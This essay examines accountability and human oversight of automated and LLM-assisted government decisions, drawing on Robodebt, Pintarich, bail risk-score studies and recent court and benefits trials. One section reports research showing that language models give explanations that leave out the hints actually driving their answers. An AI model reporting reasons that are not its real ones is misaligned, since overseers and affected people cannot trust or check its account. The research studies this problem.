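An Australian tax case raised the more basic question of whether a computer-generated letter is a decision. In 2014 a tax official typed some figures into a template, and the system produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter offered to settle his debt for about $839,000, a sum that appeared to include the interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him the letter had been a mistake and he owed more interest.

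In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The official had not read the finished letter or decided to waive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, warning that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with automation.

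The majority had a reasonable concern, because a software fault should not be able to cancel a billion dollars of tax. But the ruling lets an agency disown a letter it sent by showing that nobody had thought about it, which becomes easier the less its officials read. A better rule would let the agency correct an obvious mistake quickly but make it honor the letter once somebody had reasonably acted on it.

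Australian social security law treats a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department. This makes an official formally responsible, but that official still has to find out what the computer is deciding. The rule was already in force when Robodebt began.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a single legal framework for automated government decisions, a clear route to review, publication of the underlying rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to audit the systems. Australia has consulted on the framework but does not appear to have enacted it. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to its privacy law requires organisations, including most federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies which significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use to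 make them.

Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally permits automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, such as health records, as long as people are told about them and can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a milder change to Article 22 of the GDPR that would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. In the United States, the White House told federal agencies in an April 2025 memo to offer human review and an appeal, where appropriate, to people harmed by "high-impact" AI.

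These laws increasingly allow automated decisions and leave it to the person affected to object afterwards. This may be fine for a phone contract, where the customer can try another company. It is riskier for benefits and tax, because Mia could not take her claim to a different government, and many of the people who received Robodebt letters were poorly placed to challenge them.

### Is nobody responsible?

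The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control. If a system changes its behaviour as it learns from data, its makers and users may not be able to predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them. It doesn't make sense to blame the machine either, so there is nobody to hold responsible.

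Robodebt and MiDAS don't fit this argument because people had chosen their rules and the rules were fixed, so LLMs are a better test. Suppose a benefits agency uses an LLM to assess claims, and the LLM wrongly rejects Mia's because it misreads the date on a payslip. Nobody could have predicted that particular mistake.

But the head of the agency could have predicted that the system would make mistakes and estimated how many. Before launching it, she could have had experienced staff decide 1,000 past claims and compared their decisions with the model's. If the model wrongly rejected 30, she knew or should have known that rejecting claims without a further check would harm about 3% of applicants. She chose to accept that rate, and she can answer for it even though she did not know that Mia would be one of those harmed. A health minister who approves a vaccine is in much the same position, because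 she knows roughly how many people will have a bad reaction but not who they will be.

An agency also cannot blame its supplier or its software, as Judge McMahon held when she called ChatGPT's classifications of the cancelled grants the government's own. An institution is therefore almost always legally responsible for an automated decision.

Responsibility is harder to assign to individuals. Thousands of people worked on Robodebt, and most could truthfully have said that somebody else had approved the unlawful part. Political theorists called this the "problem of many hands" long before machine learning. Automation makes it worse by removing the caseworker who used to look at the whole file and might have objected. It can also shift blame down to someone who barely controlled the system, such as a clerk who approved 300 results a day. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in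 this position a "moral crumple zone".

One remedy is to name a senior official to answer for each system before it goes live. She would sign a statement of its legal basis and measured error rate, and would have the power to switch it off. In 2015 such an official would have had to sign a statement that averaging was lawful, which would have given her a strong personal reason to read the lawyers' warning first.

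Even then, a mistake can harm people who did not make it, as happened when the Fifth Circuit replaced the judge and the plaintiffs had to start again. An agency could reduce this harm by not collecting a disputed debt until a person has reviewed it. The royal commission recommended much the same, unless a law expressly allows collection to go ahead.

### Software that keeps a record

Automation can also make officials easier to hold to account. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that with the right rules on record-keeping, an algorithm can reveal discrimination that would stay hidden in a human mind. An official who refuses benefits to foreigners more often than to citizens may deny it, and even believe the denial. If software makes the decisions, an investigator can change the nationality on 10,000 files, run them again and count how many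 results change.

The regulator based its finding about the Dutch model on an input that anyone with access could see. A caseworker with the same bias would have left no such record. The government likewise used Robodebt's records to identify and refund hundreds of thousands of people.

This advantage depends on who can see the records. Dutch parents could not see their scores, and the documents that changed the outcome of the Robodebt litigation came out only because a new government called a royal commission. Checking an LLM's decision also requires fuller records than checking a formula's. To repeat the decision, an investigator needs the exact version of the model, the full prompt, every document it was given and the settings, and even then the output may vary. If the agency rented a commercial model, the company may have since withdrawn it.

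### Are a model's reasons its real ones?

An LLM can write a reason for every decision, but this is better than an unexplained score only if the stated reason is the actual basis for the decision.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to the prompt and looked at cases where it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

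In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers examined a model's internal workings while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total and another worked out the last digit, which together gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation seems to have come from human descriptions of arithmetic rather than from the model's own calculation.

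All of these models are now old, and written reasoning can still be useful evidence of how a model reached its answer. The research group METR found in 2025 that when a model could not do a task without writing out its steps, those steps nearly always showed whether it had used a planted clue. So the working for a long tax calculation is probably better evidence than a one-sentence justification added after a quick yes or no.

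People can't reliably explain their own reasoning either. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for the quality of the fabric, and nearly all denied that its position could have mattered. LLM judges have a similar fault when they change their ruling because the two sides are presented in a different order.

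An agency can check whether an LLM's stated reasons support the result, whatever caused the output, just as courts check an official's reasons. If a letter says that an applicant failed to prove her income, an official can look at what she sent. But sound reasons can still hide an improper basis for the decision. A model might cite missing payslips only when the applicant has a foreign surname. Each letter would look reasonable by itself, so the agency would also have to rerun a sample of cases with the surnames changed.

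The agency can avoid most of this difficulty for a debt by using a rule-based program to calculate it, because the program's steps are the actual reasons for the result. The LLM can then put those steps into plain English, and an official or another program can check that the figures match. A letter telling Mia that the calculation used earnings of $750 for every fortnight would have let her spot the mistake quickly.

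## Whether human review catches errors

Nearly every policy on government AI relies on a person to check the output. The Transportation Department wants a qualified employee to validate AI results, the federal courts tell judges to verify them, and the House lets AI draft a bill but not finalise it. Judge Wingate blamed the Mississippi order on "a lapse in human oversight". Institutions that rely on human review need some idea of how often it fails.

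### When checking costs less than writing

Suppose a benefits agency has to write 10,000 decisions. Officials can write them from scratch, or an LLM can draft them and officials can check the drafts. The average gain from using the LLM is:

> gain per decision = W − (G + R) − p(1 − d)L

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Cost of an official's time to write a decision unaided | $30 (30 minutes) |
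| G | Cost of generating a draft | $1 |
| R | Cost of an official's time to review and correct the draft | $10 (10 minutes) |
| p | Share of drafts that contain an error | 5% |
| d | Share of those errors that the official catches | 80% |
| L | Average loss from an error that nobody catches | $1,000 |

With these invented numbers, the LLM saves $19 of time per decision, or $190,000 in all. It makes 500 errors, of which officials catch 400. The other 100 cost $100,000, so the agency gains $90,000 overall. If R is greater than W, the LLM loses money even if it makes no errors. The House drafting office may be in this position, since its attorneys reportedly spend longer fixing AI drafts than writing bills themselves.

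A better model makes fewer errors, but officials who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one.

| | Errors in drafts | Share caught | Errors missed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 500 | 80% | 100 | $90,000 |
| Better model, officials equally careful | 200 | 80% | 40 | $150,000 |
| Better model, officials more trusting | 200 | 40% | 120 | $70,000 |

In the last row, the model makes less than half as many errors as before, but more wrong decisions reach the public. This happens whenever reviewers catch fewer than 50% of the errors.

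The formula understates the LLM's savings by ignoring the errors officials make when they write unaided. If officials got 1% of their own decisions wrong, they would make 100 errors too, and the original model would save the full $190,000. The formula can also make the savings look too large when an agency doesn't pay for its mistakes. Often the claimant pays the $1,000, as happened in Robodebt, and the agency's accounts then show only the time it saved.

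### What the policies assume

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) collected 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for a person to oversee government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion and can overrule the software. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

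Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Many studies have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also often reject a machine's advice when it is good. Green worries more that the promise of human oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting it because somebody will check the results, and then blame that person when the results are wrong.

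Much of this evidence concerns predictions, which are unusually hard to check. A clerk who doubts a citation can look it up, but a judge who doubts a prediction that a defendant is dangerous can only make another guess. Officials who check LLM drafts look some things up and make their own guesses about others.

### Second-guessing a risk score

The best test of the judge's task is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature or demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a crime, and these estimates lead to a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the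 recommendation.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail imposed when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail imposed when the formula recommended release | 15% | 11% |

The recommendation changed some decisions but did not make them more accurate. A decision was accurate if it released someone who would behave without bail or demanded bail from someone who wouldn't. Researchers can't observe how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it. But the cases were divided at random, so the share of people who would have behaved should be about the same whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. If judges who saw it had released more of these people without bail, they must have demanded bail from fewer of them. The researchers could therefore compare the accuracy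 of the two groups of decisions without knowing the exact error rate of either.

The formula alone would have done worse, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have behaved. An LLM the researchers tried in place of the judge also did worse.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), these judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for instance, they estimated what would have happened had she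 released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. On average, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' choices than it would have been under the algorithm's.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Dane County study counted needless bail as an error, so the formula scored worse for being harsh. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so only the ranking of defendants affected their result. A formula can rank defendants well and still set the threshold for bail in the wrong place.

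The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm because they made good use of information it lacked. They asked about mental health, drug use and whether someone could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who was arrested for a violent crime while on release. A court would struggle to identify the better judges in advance, since both groups had similar experience and politics, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, puts the sample at 62 judges, so only about six outperformed the algorithm.

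The formula for the benefits agency leaves out the errors that officials introduce when they override sound drafts. In the last row of the example, officials catch 80 of the 200 errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 sound drafts, they add 98 new errors, which brings the total to 218, compared with 200 if no one had reviewed the drafts.

Virginia's experience with risk scores in sentencing was similar. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed some sentences in response to the scores but departed from them in systematic ways. The study detected no gain in public safety, and imprisonment did not fall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the recommendations implied. An earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper found that judges seemed to use the scores less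 over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from studies like these that judges do not over-rely on risk scores, and that fears of automation bias in court look exaggerated. This is a fair reading of the evidence on scores, but it may not apply to LLMs, because a judge who rejects an LLM's draft has to write another, while ignoring a score takes no extra work.

### Checking a draft against the file

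The largest court in Los Angeles is a good place to test human review of LLM output, because it reviews many files that no opposing lawyer will read. Only 6% of defendants in its debt collection cases respond. When a defendant does not respond, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment. The court's lawyers have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements.

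*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases that debt buyers had won by default. In 4%, a serious defect, such as a lawsuit filed after the legal deadline, should have prevented any judgment. In another 10%, the debt buyer asked for too much money, and 32% contained errors that the debt buyer should have had to fix before getting a judgment.

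The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and copies the passages it needs. Ordinary software searches the file for each passage and discards any it cannot find. The LLM then recommends whether the requirement is satisfied, with the remaining quotations highlighted in the original document. In a randomised trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training, some with the assistant and some without.

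| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company proved the date of the last payment and sued in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| The company proved the balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| The company proved the debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| The company proved who had owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| The request does not exceed the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

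Students with the assistant were right more often than unaided students and spent 26% less time on each requirement. They also beat the AI working alone on six of the seven requirements, although chance could explain those small margins. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right.

Most files met most requirements, so these percentages reflect avoiding false alarms more than catching errors. In the last row, total accuracy was almost the same in both groups, but students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 excessive requests, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it. The number caught rose only from 8 to 9 out of 11 for defects that should have blocked a judgment completely, and fell from 13 to 12 out of 19 for faulty addresses.

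Without any AI, beginner students with a checklist and ten minutes caught most of the serious defects. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although the researchers found blocking defects in six. The court might gain as much from more time and a checklist as from an LLM assistant, though more than doubling its lawyers' hours would probably cost more than the assistant.

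*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Colorado in which unemployment officials had to check and rewrite follow-up questions that an LLM drafted for claimants and employers. Eight officials worked on 200 old claims, with the LLM in some weeks and without it in others. Six colleagues then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the LLM had helped draft.

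The LLM saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and the colleagues found no difference in quality. The LLM sped up cases that were already quick, but in complicated ones the officials spent the saved time editing. In the formula, G + R was about equal to W. Yet all eight officials rated the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that it worked.

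Two officials, whose unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues', did write clearly better questionnaires with the LLM. The LLM's unedited drafts also tended to beat the questionnaires the agency had actually sent out, though on only 90 comparisons. The model was small enough to run on the agency's own system and is now old. A stronger one might need less editing, but the trial provides no evidence that it would.

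The largest experiment produced the most encouraging result. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who got it with the general course. The researchers estimate that a district with a typical share of these trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%.

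Appeals fell slightly, and measures of the judges' writing held steady or improved. These are indirect signs of quality, because a well-written ruling can be wrong, and a litigant has to suspect a mistake before appealing. But the training also led judges to make fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers take a long time to verify, and more requests to improve or summarise text they already had. A judge who wrote a paragraph can tell whether the polished version still says what she meant. Training of this kind raises d even if people are no more vigilant, because it steers them towards tasks where they can spot the mistakes.

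### Why people approve mistakes

Four minutes for 55 pages is about four seconds a page, too fast for anyone to check a file properly. An agency that buys an LLM to save time is likely to shorten the review as well, because managers see the time saved immediately but learn of missed errors much later, if at all.

LLM drafts also lack the clumsy sentences that often warn a reader about careless work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, examiners marked LLM answers to the Polish appeal chamber's exam and found errors they called "cardinal" in polished legal prose. One comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". An official who reads quickly will miss these errors.

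Reviewers may also become less skilled. Green cites research showing that people can lose abilities they stop practising once a machine does part of their job. This would matter most for omissions. A reviewer can check a false sentence, but she will notice that a draft has overlooked a claimant's illness only if she would have thought to ask about it herself. Trials lasting a few weeks would not detect such a decline.

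Finally, a reviewer may have good reasons to approve a draft that she doubts. She may lack the authority to refuse it, or have to justify every refusal in writing, as judges in China reportedly must. She also bears sole blame if she wrongly overrides the software, whereas if she approves a wrong result, she can say that she followed the recommendation.

Some evidence suggests that judges respond to this incentive. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and Albright thinks this may be because they reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more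 likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Naming one person to answer for each decision could therefore make that person more likely to follow the software's recommendations, unless she also answers for the errors she approves.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

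The EU is unusual in having a law that addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output and "remain aware" of this tendency. Overseers must also have the training and authority to disregard or reverse the output.

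These duties would help a clerk who has no power to refuse. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A supplier might try to comply by displaying a warning about over-reliance, which a clerk with four minutes per case would soon dismiss out of habit. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law concentrates on suppliers and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

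The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the recent delay did not change the oversight duties. The EU could use the extra year to publish guidance on how to measure whether oversight works.

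### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies catch errors before they do harm, while others only measure how many get through.

| Remedy | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | Catches errors | Students who labelled the Los Angeles files separately disagreed on up to 12% of answers to a requirement |
| Checking citations against the source | Catches errors | The Los Angeles trial tested it as part of the assistant |
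| Planted errors | Measures the share caught | Airports use it, but none of the trials above did |
| Random samples redone from scratch | Measures the errors that remain | Researchers used a fresh review to audit the Los Angeles court |
| Disclosure of AI use | Alerts the reader | None of the trials above compared labelled and unlabelled drafts |
| Right of appeal | Corrects errors afterwards | Robodebt showed how little it can achieve alone |
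| Second model as checker | Catches errors cheaply | Mixed results when researchers compared models with experts |

A second reader who caught 80% of what the first one missed would cut the original 100 missed errors to 20. This would save $80,000, but another 10,000 reviews would cost $100,000. Second reviews become worthwhile once a missed error costs more than $1,250, so an agency should keep them for serious decisions. The $80,000 estimate is also optimistic, because a second reader will often miss the same errors as the first. A second reader who sees the first one's verdict beforehand provides little independent check, which is a weakness of any rule that merely adds a signature.

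The evidence is strongest for checking every citation. Software can confirm that a quotation exists, and a person can then judge whether it supports the point. Worledge and colleagues cite another experiment, with 206 law students, in which highlighting the important passages of a legal complaint cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. Directing people to the relevant source text seems to work better than giving them a summary in its place. But citation checks cannot reveal what a draft left out, so reviewers also need a list of the questions that every decision must answer.

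An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as airports do when they put images of weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. Suppose it mixed 100 drafts with known mistakes into the reviewers' usual work. If they caught 80, the agency could estimate that they catch about 80% of such errors, give or take eight percentage points. The planted mistakes have to be as subtle as real ones, or the estimate will be too high, and the agency must have a reliable way to withdraw the test drafts before they reach a claimant.

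An agency can estimate how many real errors get through by having experienced staff redo some cases without seeing the draft. Redoing 400 of the 10,000 decisions would cost about $12,000. If four were wrong, the best estimate would be 100 errors in all, though the true number could plausibly be between 30 and 250. A check this size would reveal a disastrous error rate but not a slow decline in accuracy within one year. It would also keep staff in practice at deciding cases unaided. Colorado's unemployment system already has a basis for this, since federal and state teams review a random sample of decisions every quarter.

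Disclosure takes little effort, but the label "AI assisted with this letter" gives a claimant almost nothing to act on if every letter carries it. It would be more useful to disclose which documents the LLM used and which facts an official confirmed. A claimant could then notice if the LLM had not used her medical report.

People harmed by a mistake have a strong motive to find it, but relying on appeals leaves the work to them, as Green also objects. Where only 6% of people respond to a lawsuit, few are likely to appeal the judgment. An agency could make each appeal more useful by checking every similar case for the same error.

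A second model can read every draft for a few cents, but one study suggests it should not do all the checking. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports a comparison between an LLM grader and four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Their agreement on whether the appeal should change the result scored 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grader's marks for the quality of legal reasoning correlated fairly strongly with the experts' (0.71), but the correlation was only 0.45 for factual consistency, which is what most needed checking in the Mississippi order.

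A second model is more useful for deciding which drafts a person should review closely, as in the tax system that accepted an answer only when two methods agreed. This works best when the two checks miss different errors, because a draft with an error that both miss will look safer than it is.

Green proposes that, before any of these measures, an agency should have to publish a written case for using the software, including evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval. This would slow down harmless projects too, so it makes most sense for decisions that can take away someone's home, income or freedom. The evidence need not take years to gather, since Colorado ran its trial with eight officials and 200 old claims. But approval should not be permanent, because officials who catch 80% of planted errors in their first month may catch far fewer a year later, after reading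 thousands of error-free drafts.
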